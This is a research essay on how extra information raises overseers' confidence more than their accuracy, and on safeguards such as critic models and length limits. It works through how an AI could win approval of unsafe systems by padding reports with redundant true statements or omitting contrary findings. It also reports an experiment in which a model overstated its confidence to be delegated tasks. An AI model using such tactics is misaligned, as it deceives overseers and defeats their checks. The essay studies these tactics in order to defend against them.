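# Critics, debate, length limits and calibration feedback as safeguards against overseer overconfidence

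## How more information can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Psychologists call people overconfident when their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Since the 1960s, psychologists have repeatedly found that extra information can widen this gap, because people who learn more about a case tend to become more confident in their judgment, often without becoming more accurate.

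This finding matters for the supervision of AI systems, which now write code, analyse data and draft reports that somebody has to approve. The person approving the work usually relies in part on the AI's own account of what it did. If a fuller account makes that person more confident but no more accurate, an AI could win undeserved approval without saying anything false, and a rule against lying would not prevent this. Researchers have studied several possible safeguards: a second model that criticises the report, a debate between two models, a limit on the report's length, and feedback that teaches people how far to trust their own confidence. How much these safeguards can help depends on when more information inflates confidence, and by how much.

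### Evidence, calibration and discrimination

An *overseer* is the person or weaker model that must approve, reject or grade an AI's work, relying partly on what the AI reports. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a software patch works and starts at even odds. The AI reports that the patch passed a test. Working patches pass this test 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* of the report is the first figure divided by the second:

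likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the patch works) / P(evidence if it is faulty) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds as the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%.

*Diagnosticity*, measured by the likelihood ratio, is how far an item of evidence should move belief between two hypotheses, given what the overseer already knows. Suppose the AI adds that the patch passed the same test a second time, and that the test always gives the same result on the same patch. Given the first pass, the second was certain whether or not the patch works, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A true statement of this kind is a *redundant item*. An overseer who mistakes it for new evidence multiplies the odds by three again and ends at 9 to 1, raising their confidence from 75% to 90%.

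Two properties of confidence need separate names. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct at that confidence: of all the judgments made at 75%, three quarters should turn out right. *Discrimination* is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, whatever the average level. The simplest measure of a calibration failure is

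overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses a common measure of discrimination, the "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

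The table shows four imaginary overseers. Each reads the same 100 answers from an AI, 60 of them correct, and states a probability that each answer is correct. Ties count as half in the last column.

| Overseer | Stated confidence | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on every answer | 90% | 30 points | 0.50 |
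| C | 90% on the correct answers, 80% on the wrong ones | 86% | 26 points | 1.00 |
| D | 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 30% on the other 50 (15 correct) | 60% | 0 points | 0.81 |

Overseer A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to reject. Overseer C is badly overconfident, yet anyone who knew C's habits could reject every answer C rated 80% and never make a mistake. A safeguard that lowers average confidence may therefore turn a B into an A, which is less confident but no better at spotting bad answers.

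Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, measured both calibration and discrimination (which they call "resolution") in three experiments on visual and other perceptual tasks. People were underconfident on easy judgments and overconfident on hard ones, and their discrimination fell as the judgments got harder. An experiment on information therefore has to keep the cases equally hard across conditions, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of difficulty for the effect of information.

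Good evidence should make an overseer more confident. *Confidence inflation* refers only to cases where confidence rises more than accuracy does.

### Horse races, a clinical case and ball games

The best-known demonstration is a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described while it was still under way in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to a finance audience in May 1973. Richards Heuer later retold the study for intelligence analysts in a chapter that the blog post *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012) excerpts. Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables from past-performance charts, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, and chose the 5 he would most want, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. The handicappers predicted each of 40 past races four times, once at each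 level of information, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

With 5 variables, the experts picked the winner 17% of the time in fields of ten horses and expected to be right 19% of the time, which is very good calibration. With 10 variables, accuracy was still 17%, but confidence had risen to 24%. With 40, accuracy was again 17% and confidence was more than 30%, according to the online textbook chapter *Additional information*. Overconfidence thus rose from 2 percentage points to more than 13, even though the experts had picked the variables they considered most useful.

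Average accuracy stayed flat, but individual results varied. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on a trading blog, reproduces part of the talk, in which Slovic calls the average "somewhat misleading". With more information, three of the eight handicappers got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident, which makes the rise in confidence the more robust finding. Eight people are too few to estimate what share of experts gain from extra data.

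Stuart Oskamp had found much the same in 1965. He gave 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, a real patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient. Accuracy rose from about 26% to about 28%, where guessing would give 20%, while mean confidence rose from about 33% to about 53%. *Additional information* describes the pattern as an early ceiling on accuracy while confidence keeps rising. The number of judges is tolerable, but they all assessed the same patient, and a different patient's later instalments might have been more revealing.

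*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies on this question. In one, as described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the outcomes of games from information about the teams, without learning which schools were playing. The paper reports that confidence rose substantially more than accuracy as people received more information, which is confidence inflation as defined above. The result is often retold as no gain in accuracy, but the paper's claim leaves open the possibility that the extra information improved accuracy somewhat.

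Withholding the school names seems to have been a sensible precaution, given the results of basketball experiments from the year before. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict National Basketball Association games. Everyone saw the win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the team names. Among basketball fans, seeing the names raised confidence but lowered accuracy, though the fans believed the names helped them. People who knew the names relied less on the statistics, in part because they preferred to back familiar teams against the odds. In the last of the four experiments, fans bet real money, and those who knew the names earned less while still believing that the names helped.

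This result is stronger than Slovic's because a true and apparently relevant fact lowered accuracy. The two studies also added different kinds of information. The handicappers got more of the same sort of data, while the fans got a fact that brought up their existing feelings about the teams.

More information sometimes reduces overconfidence. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated quantities and gave a range for each, chosen so that they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below it and a 5% chance of falling above it. The ranges were too narrow, as they nearly always are in such experiments, but with more information people gave wider ranges and better estimates, and their overconfidence fell. This may be because stating a range makes people think about how they could be wrong, whereas picking a winner does not. More generally, *Role of actively openminded thinking in information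 acquisition accuracy and calibration* points out that people rarely overthink before making an estimate, and that nobody gets criticised for drawing conclusions from too large a sample. For most judgments, looking at too little evidence is probably a bigger danger than looking at too much, and any remedy that cuts information has to address that risk.

### Explanations written by AI

In the older experiments, the extra information was facts about the case, but an overseer of AI mostly gets text in which a model explains or defends its answer. Steyvers and colleagues tested how the length of such text affects people's confidence in an answer. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions from a test that ranges from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5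 or PaLM2. Others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

The experiment on length involved 179 of the participants and used explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The answer stayed the same at every length, so a longer explanation could only help people tell good answers from bad, not make the answer more likely to be right.

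Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. They were also more confident after short explanations than after the bare nine-word statement, with a Bayes factor above 100. Yet the mean AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, and the Bayes factor for that comparison, 0.23, is moderate evidence of no difference.

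Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. First, most participants knew little about the subjects and generally accepted the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they got 51% right with GPT-3.5's help, while the model alone got 52%. An expert might notice a flaw in a long explanation that a layperson would miss. Second, the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so discrimination had little chance of being good in any condition. When they later selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. So participants could use a diagnostic cue when they had one, but they still didn't answer a larger share of questions correctly.

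*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail in AI responses, which is not quite the same as varying their length. Low-detail responses had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and high-detail responses had at least two of each. The 304 participants rated their belief in a factual claim or their agreement with an opinion on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI response, and could then change their rating. High-detail responses moved beliefs an estimated 3.72 points further toward the AI's position than low-detail responses did, and made participants more likely to change sides.

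That is an effect on persuasion, and the experiment cannot show whether the added confidence was false. The AI was always right on the factual claims, by design, so participants did well to move toward its answers, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. The opinion questions had no correct answer to compare with. Wu and colleagues establish that detail makes responses more persuasive. Whether that helps or harms the overseer depends on how often the AI is right, which this experiment held at 100%.

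In a May 2026 study, the AI was sometimes wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly seven times in ten. A quarter of the participants saw only that. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

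The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), and there was no evidence that they substantially affected calibration. This finding deserves as much weight as the Steyvers result because the study had a larger sample than the length experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, and they did not find the damage to calibration that they had predicted persuasive text would cause.

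The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Marusich and colleagues defined good calibration as a steep positive relation between a person's confidence, rated from 1 to 7, and whether the person was right. In the terms used above, that is closer to discrimination, and Steyvers and colleagues also found no change in discrimination. A rating from 1 to 7 cannot be subtracted from a share of correct answers, so the Marusich study does not show whether average overconfidence rose. The amount of text was also similar across its three styles, so only the comparison between "prediction alone" and "prediction plus explanation" tested the effect of quantity. Participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which may have kept their confidence in check, and overseers seldom get such feedback in practice.

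People did, however, follow the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from trials where the AI was wrong. People showed less ability to tell when to ignore the prediction than they did when it came without an explanation. This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but if it holds up, an explanation can lead people to follow more wrong predictions without any sign of this in their confidence ratings.

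In the other study from May 2026, *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report that well-written explanations failed to improve accuracy on any of five tasks "while inflating self-reported confidence". The same two models that wrote the explanations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments, which concerned forecasts of one household's electricity use. The paper is therefore no evidence about human psychology, as its limitations section states, but it is still relevant here because an overseer may be a model.

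The detailed results are weaker than the headline finding suggests. In the first task, raters estimated how far off a forecast was. Adding an explanation to the data they already had raised their mean confidence from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.62). In the second task, some raters' prompts contained an explanation written for a different forecast, as a control. Genuine explanations raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.002), and mismatched ones raised it to 3.90, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. This hints that fluent text alone was enough to raise confidence, but the rise was only about a tenth of a point, and confidence did not rise in two further tasks.

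In the last task, the researchers corrupted some of the input data to make the forecasts built on it unreliable, then asked the raters which forecasts to trust. Explanations reduced the share of unreliable forecasts that the raters caught from 30% to 15%. They also slightly increased approval of the sound forecasts, from 95.0% to 98.3%, so they seem to have made the raters more likely to approve forecasts in general. The raters' confidence hardly changed. Together with the extra reliance that Marusich and colleagues saw in people, this suggests that tests of a safeguard should count wrongful approvals as well as measure confidence.

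### Why confidence outruns accuracy

One proposed cause is that people use the amount of evidence as a cue to its quality. This is a reasonable habit, because people who can say a lot in support of an answer are more often right than people who can say nothing. The cue fails when the additional items repeat each other, or when whoever supplies them can produce them at will. If people rely on this cue, even uninformative text should raise their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' results with long explanations fit that prediction well, and the Lukassen study's results with mismatched explanations fit it loosely.

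The second cause, Tsai and colleagues suggest, is that people do not adjust for the cognitive limitations that keep them from using additional information well. On this account, the new information could improve a statistical model's predictions, but a person holding forty variables in mind cannot make use of it and still feels as sure as someone who could. Slovic's handicappers partly show how this happens. When they judged the same race a second time, they often changed their rankings, and they changed them more when they had more information. This was true whether Slovic counted changes in the top pick, changes in any of the five ranks, or the total distance the horses moved in the rankings. The extra variables therefore made the handicappers' judgments noisier, but they did not lower their confidence to reflect this.

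In a 1974 article in *Science*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed that people feel confident when all the evidence points the same way. Items of evidence agree most reliably when they are redundant, but redundant items support a less accurate prediction than the same number of independent ones. Redundant evidence can therefore make people more confident while adding little to their accuracy.

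These causes can operate together, but they would need different remedies. An overseer who relies on the number of items needs to know which ones are repeats. An overseer who cannot combine forty good variables needs fewer variables or a formula, and confirming that each variable is sound would help little.

### The dilution effect

One well-established finding seems to point the other way. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley showed that irrelevant information can make judgments *less* extreme, which they called the dilution effect. People who are told that a student studies 31 hours a week predict high grades. If they are also told that the student plays tennis and is of average height, they predict grades closer to the average.

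A simple explanation is that people average the strength of their evidence instead of adding it up, as Bayes' rule requires. A strong item with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises belief from 50% to 90%, and adding an irrelevant item with a ratio of 1 should leave it there. Someone who averages the two items (on the logarithmic scale, where the strengths of independent items add up) treats the evidence as having a ratio of 3 and falls to 75%. Someone who goes by the amount of evidence rises above 90%. Averaging can lower belief even when the second item supports the conclusion. If that item has a ratio of 1.5, belief should rise to about 93%, but the averager falls to about 79%.

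Whether extra material dilutes an overseer's judgment or inflates their confidence probably depends on how the material looks and what the overseer has to report. Dilution seems more likely when an obviously irrelevant item accompanies one or two strong ones, and when the task is to predict an amount or estimate a probability. Inflation seems more likely when the items look relevant and agree with the leading answer, especially if the overseer picks an answer first and then rates their confidence. Slovic's and Oskamp's participants were in the second situation, as is a reviewer who approves a piece of work and then says how confident they are.

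The boundary is not sharp. The mismatched explanations in the Lukassen study had no bearing on the forecast in question, yet if anything confidence went up, perhaps because they still read like competent analysis of an electricity forecast. Professional responsibility may not solve the problem. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed more dilution, because they tried harder to use all the information they had, including what they should have ignored.

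## How a truthful AI could inflate an overseer's confidence

In most of the experiments on information and confidence, nobody chose the extra information to make people more confident, but an AI that benefits from approval might do so. *Truthful overconfidence exploitation* means making only true statements, chosen because they inflate an overseer's confidence. The AI doesn't need to intend this as a person would, because training it on approval can favour whichever true statements win approval.

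### Truthful but misleading statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, distinguishes broad from narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful AI avoids lying, avoids misleading people with true statements, and is clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. Narrow truthfulness only requires an AI to avoid stating falsehoods, regardless of why it makes a statement or how the listener reacts. It almost never requires the AI to disclose anything in particular, since the AI may always stay silent.

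Evans and colleagues recommend the narrow standard because it is easier to enforce. If a standard is vague, developers don't know what it requires and outsiders can't tell who has broken it. They accept that a narrowly truthful AI could still cherry-pick evidence, and suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. An AI that had misled the user would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or break the standard by stating a falsehood.

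This remedy depends on an AI that will answer and can predict what the research would show. Its answers about why it chose certain statements are harder to check, because without reliable tools for inspecting a model's internals, evaluators have only indirect evidence of its reasons. The overseer also has to think of asking, and has little reason to if they already feel sure.

A badly chosen measure of truthfulness could even encourage padding. Evans and colleagues note that if evaluators divided the number of falsehoods by the total number of claims, an AI could improve its score by making lots of obviously true claims.

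*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts AI deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which technically true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. A rule against falsehoods covers only fabrication. Padding a report with redundant items seems to be pragmatic distortion, because readers naturally take each item on a list as separate evidence.

### A worked example

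The following example uses invented numbers. An AI reports on whether a new system is safe to deploy, and the overseer approves any system they think is at least 90% likely to be safe. The prior probability that this system is safe is 50%. It has passed a day-long trial in which it had to avoid a list of prohibited actions. Safe systems pass this trial 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time, the same rates as for the software patch. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 again and should raise the overseer's belief to 75%.

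The AI then adds four true statements. The system took no prohibited action in the morning, and none in the afternoon. It did not copy its own files, and it did not switch off its logs. Copying files and switching off logs were both on the prohibited list, so all four statements follow from the pass and are redundant items. Suppose that each would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if the overseer had known nothing else about the trial. An overseer who still counts each one as 1.5 gets the wrong answer:

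correct odds = 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, or 75%

overseer's odds = 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 15.2, or 93.8%

The overseer approves the system, and every statement in the report was true. Near the threshold, the decision depends on the exact numbers. Three of the four statements would have been enough for approval, taking the overseer to 91.0%. But an overseer who counted each of the four as 1.3 would have reached only 89.5% and withheld approval.

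Suppose 100 of 200 systems are safe, and the trial passes 90 of the safe ones and 30 of the unsafe ones. If the AI pads every report in the same way, the overseer approves all 120, including the 30 unsafe ones. An overseer who ignored the padding would put the odds that each is safe at 3 to 1, or 75%, and would approve none of them yet. Passing one more independent test with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a system's odds to 9 to 1, which meets the 90% required for approval.

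In the omission variant, the AI also knows of a contrary finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and leaves it out. Given everything the AI knows, the odds are 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the correct belief is 50%. The table shows what the overseer would believe with and without each problem.

| | Overseer counts the repeats | Overseer ignores the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| AI omits the contrary finding | 93.8% | 75.0% |
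| AI discloses the contrary finding | 83.5% | 50.0% |

Fixing either problem would prevent approval here, but the overseer reaches the correct belief only if both are fixed. Anyone who understands the trial can spot the repeats by reading the report, whereas finding the omission requires information from outside it. Asking the AI whether it has reported everything it knows might expose the omission, but wouldn't help with the repeats.

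### Correlation neglect

The overseer in the example treats related signals as if they were independent, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. Several experiments have found it in people, including one that Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published in 2019.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines an AI's judgment with their own and treats the two sets of evidence as independent when they overlap. Because of the overlap, the AI adds less than it would if its evidence were new, and the person also counts the shared evidence twice. An overseer would be in a similar position if they formed a first impression from an AI's report and later took the AI's conclusion as confirmation of that impression.

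Using a model as the overseer may reduce the problem without removing it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it examined were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also reports that models weighted a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the transcript confirmed that source. An AI might therefore get an overseer to give a result extra weight by attributing it to several sources, although false attributions would break a truthfulness rule.

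### How much a sender can gain from correlation neglect

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (2022), worked out how far someone could exploit this mistake. In their model, a sender and a receiver share a prior over a finite set of states of the world. The sender designs *m* signals and commits to the design before the state is known. The receiver knows exactly how reliable each signal is on its own, but wrongly assumes that the signals are independent once the state is fixed.

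This models a truthful sender well because each signal is as reliable as it appears. The sender deceives only through how the signals vary together.

Let p(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and let μᵢ(ω) be the belief that signal *i* would justify on its own. The receiver's belief is then

belief in ω ∝ [μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω)] / p(ω)^(m−1)

with the results scaled so that they sum to 1 across states. Each μᵢ already includes the prior, so the division removes the extra copies of it. With two states, the formula amounts to multiplying the prior odds by every signal's likelihood ratio, as the overseer did in the worked example.

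Levy and colleagues prove that with enough signals the sender can achieve *full manipulation*. The sender can pick any target belief for each state, and as the number of signals grows, the probability that the receiver's belief ends up arbitrarily close to the target approaches 1.

An AI that wants approval whether or not the system is safe has an easier task, since it wants the overseer to hold the same belief in every state. Levy and colleagues show that such a sender only has to repeat one signal. In their construction, applied to the 50% prior and 90% threshold, the sender uses a test that safe systems always pass and reports the result *m* times. If an unsafe system passes with probability q, a pass reported m times raises the receiver's odds that the system is safe to (1/q)^m. The sender makes q as high as the threshold allows, which is (1/9)^(1/m).

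| Times reported | Real likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Receiver's belief | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 61% | 90% | 64% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 53% | 90% | 90% |

Repetition lets the sender get the same approval with weaker evidence, so the receiver approves more unsafe systems. The first row is the right baseline because even a receiver who makes no mistakes approves some unsafe systems at a 90% threshold.

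Full manipulation also covers the goal of making the receiver wrong whichever state is true. Levy and colleagues give the example of a receiver who starts at 50% and a sender who wants them to be at least two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. One signal achieves this a third of the time, and two copies of a weaker signal achieve it about 41% of the time. Adding more copies alone can never raise this past half, because a signal that points to a state must occur more often when that state is true.

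To do better, the sender makes the signals disagree in a planned way. Suppose each of three signals is right two thirds of the time. The sender arranges for all three to be right half the time, and for one to be right and two wrong the other half. Each signal is still right two thirds of the time overall, but the receiver goes with the majority and is wrong half the time. With ten signals, each right 60% of the time, the sender can fool the receiver two thirds of the time.

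In the three-signal design, a unanimous result is always right and a two-to-one majority is always wrong, so someone who understood the design could always work out the truth. The receiver is fooled because they assume the signals are independent.

With very many signals, the receiver expects the share pointing each way to be close to its average, so even a slight departure looks conclusive. The sender can therefore use almost uninformative signals, which it is free to arrange because they are nearly as common in one state as in the other. When signals are few, each has to be more informative to move the receiver far enough, which restricts what the sender can arrange. The sender may then face a trade-off, because disagreement between signals is more powerful than repetition but harder to arrange.

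Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the receiver notices no correlation and the sender can design any signals. An AI that reports on tests somebody else has already run has much less freedom, but an AI agent that chooses which tests to run comes closer to their model.

The size of the effect also depends on the bias being correlation neglect. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers with other biases, such as moving only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule implies. Senders often gain from giving these receivers information in several rounds, but their power stays limited however many rounds they use. Real overseers may well have both biases, in which case their partial updating would offset some of the double counting.

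### Choosing which facts to report

Choosing which facts to leave out can be difficult, even though repeating a fact takes no skill. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) asks how much computation this choice requires. A sender has a collection of true facts and must determine whether some selection of them would bring the receiver's belief in a claim to a threshold.

Wojtowicz proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts. The problem is hard because each fact can change the significance of all the others.

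The published proof has a gap. It relies on a puzzle in which the chosen sets must not overlap, but the proof's condition only guarantees that no element belongs to all of them. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} satisfy that condition even though every pair overlaps. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use a different puzzle, set cover, instead. Suppose each fact rules out some rival explanations but also rules out one of the ways the claim could be true. The sender then has to eliminate the main rivals using as few facts as possible, which is the set cover problem, known to be NP-complete.

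The theorem does not show that overseers are safe from a capable AI, because it concerns the hardest cases and many real ones are easy. If the facts are independent given the truth, the sender can report those that favour the claim and omit the rest. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, which a computer can check one by one. Wojtowicz compares persuasion to proving mathematical theorems, which mathematicians do regularly even though it is harder than checking a proof. An AI needs a selection that works in the case at hand, so a method that usually finds one may be good enough.

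The theorem suggests that skill and computing power make a persuader more effective, since finding a persuasive selection of facts can take a lot of searching. A more capable AI might find misleading selections that a weaker one would miss. Anyone looking for a selection that would support the opposite conclusion can face the same difficulty.

It is easy to check that the reported facts would persuade the receiver, but to judge whether the selection is fair, the overseer would need to know about the unreported facts. The model's receiver also never considers why the sender chose these facts. A more suspicious overseer might take a missing test result as a bad sign.

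### What has been demonstrated

Experiments have found both confidence inflation and correlation neglect in people. Levy and colleagues' theorem shows what a sender could do with correlation neglect in an idealised model. These results don't establish whether an AI limited to true statements would learn to exploit either weakness.

The closest evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), in which models argued for conspiracy theories. When the researchers required a model to use only true statements, it failed to argue for the conspiracy in 14.8% of conversations. A review of 60 of these found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it still had 64% as much effect as the unrestricted standard model. The paper suggests that the model did this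 by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

A truth requirement therefore helped considerably, but most of the persuasive effect remained in the conversations where the model tried to persuade. The experiment still differs from oversight in two ways. The researchers instructed the model to persuade rather than training it on anyone's confidence, and its audience was judging conspiracy theories rather than the AI's own work.

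Models that are free to lie seem to rarely deceive using only true statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 51% of conversations with AI persuaders contained false statements and 37% contained true but misleading ones. Among all 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 1.4% contained misleading statements without any false ones. This is weak evidence about what a model would do if it could not lie. More worryingly, human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so a rule against misleading statements might be difficult to enforce.

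*JANUS* (2026) evaluates whether having a goal distorts how a model presents facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model plays a prosecutor who tries to maximise the probability of conviction. The model is allowed to use 31 persuasion strategies, forbidden to use 11 others, and told to argue only from the evidence. This setup is close to that of a truthful AI inflating an overseer's confidence, but the prosecutor's goal is a conviction, which isn't the same as making the judge more confident than the evidence warrants.

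A limited search of research preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that restricted a model to true statements and rewarded it for an overseer's confidence. We can therefore only infer that an AI trained this way would learn to exploit overseers' overconfidence with true statements. The inference seems reasonable, because padding takes little skill and human confidence responds to it, but nobody appears to have measured how strong the effect would be or how quickly it would emerge.

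### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) shows an AI distorting confidence to win work, but it does so by stating falsehoods. In the game, an AI agent reports how confident it is, and a user then decides whether to hand it a task or do the task themselves. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The game lasts two rounds, so an agent that fails in the first can lose its reputation in the second.

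Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed every report, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent facing a hard task could claim high confidence without damaging its reputation.

They tested the idea with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model learned from its instructions whether its true chance of success was 85% or 15%, then chose which of the two to report. When the true chance was 15%, it reported 85% in 56% of cases. The prompt described it as a "strategic" agent whose reports need not match the truth, so the result shows what the model does when it has permission to misreport and a reason to do so.

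The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its overconfidence was 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 inside it. The game also made the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Its mean confidence was 28.5 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

A rule against false statements would in principle forbid this behaviour, since the model reported a probability that differed from its own estimate. The overconfidence was also in the AI's reports, and the user was a simulated Bayesian reasoner with none of the human weaknesses discussed above. The experiment supports the claim that a reward for being relied on can distort what a model reports, but it doesn't show that a model would switch to padding or omission if it could not misreport.

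Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the potential gains from delegation because of the model's behaviour in the simpler version of the game. Of that loss, 71% would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent chose its reports, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed. Similarly, a careful reader of a truthful report can discount padding that repeats findings but cannot recover a finding that the AI left out.

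### Four yardsticks for a safeguard

Four measures can show whether a safeguard helps. The last column gives the result for each in the basic worked example, where the AI pads its reports on the 120 systems that passed the trial and there is no safeguard.

| Yardstick | How to measure it | Without a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overconfidence | Mean confidence minus share correct, with and without the safeguard | 18.8 points |
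| Change in discrimination | AUC, with and without the safeguard | 0.50 |
| Wrong approvals | Share of unsafe systems that the overseer approves | 30 of 100 |
| Information cost | Useful evidence, justified confidence or time that the safeguard makes the overseer lose | None |

Removing the repeats would eliminate the overconfidence and the wrong approvals, but the AUC would stay at 0.50 because the overseer would still be equally confident about every system that passed. To tell the safe systems from the unsafe ones, the overseer would need new evidence, such as a second test or a contrary finding the AI had withheld.

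No single measure is enough. Telling the overseer to subtract 20 points from their confidence would lower it to 73.8%, very close to the correct figure, and would prevent all 30 wrong approvals. But the overseer would also subtract 20 points after reading an unpadded report of two independent passes, where their 90% was justified, and would then not approve a system that met the standard. Wrongly deleting the second pass as a repeat would do similar harm, lowering a justified 90% to 75%.

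## Critic models that flag weak or repeated evidence

A *critic* is a model that comments on another model's report for the overseer without arguing for an answer of its own. To counter padding, a critic would split the report into claims, estimate how much each one adds given the others, and flag for the overseer those that add little. In the padded safety report, it should flag the four statements that follow from the passed trial, but not the trial itself.

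In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that catches obvious or repeated claims but doesn't flag them to an overseer. They wanted to fix a common measure of factual accuracy in long texts, the share of claims that check out. They trained a language model to write biographies full of obvious or repetitive claims. Without the filter, ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, repetitive ones 78.0% and uninformative ones 83.0%, so padding raised the score, much as Evans and colleagues had feared. With the filter, the scores were 49.6%, 21.9% and 36.2%.

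The filter selects the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. A claim counts as informative if it would be improbable given only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. The rule against implied claims also removes repeats that the splitting step can create. For example, a splitter may take a sentence about someone's "excellent communication and interpersonal skills" and extract the whole claim, then each half again.

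The filter also lowered the scores of ordinary texts by 0.4 to 12.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and the scoring method. Jiang and colleagues did not use human ratings of the texts, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from discarding claims that deserved credit.

A critic for overseers would need a measure of value other than surprise, because a surprising claim may not help show whether a system is safe. For example, a test may be unlikely to finish at exactly 2:37 p.m., but that is equally unlikely whether or not the system is safe.

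### Estimating what each claim adds

The natural measure of a claim's value is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio given the other claims. There are several ways to condition on the other claims, and the choice matters most when claims repeat each other. The table shows how four methods would score two identical copies of a claim, and which copies a critic would flag if it flagged every claim that scored close to zero.

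| Method | First copy | Second copy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one claim at a time | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Add claims in sequence | Full value | 0 | Second |
| Average over every possible sequence | Half | Half | Neither |
| Score each claim alone | Full value | Full value | Neither |

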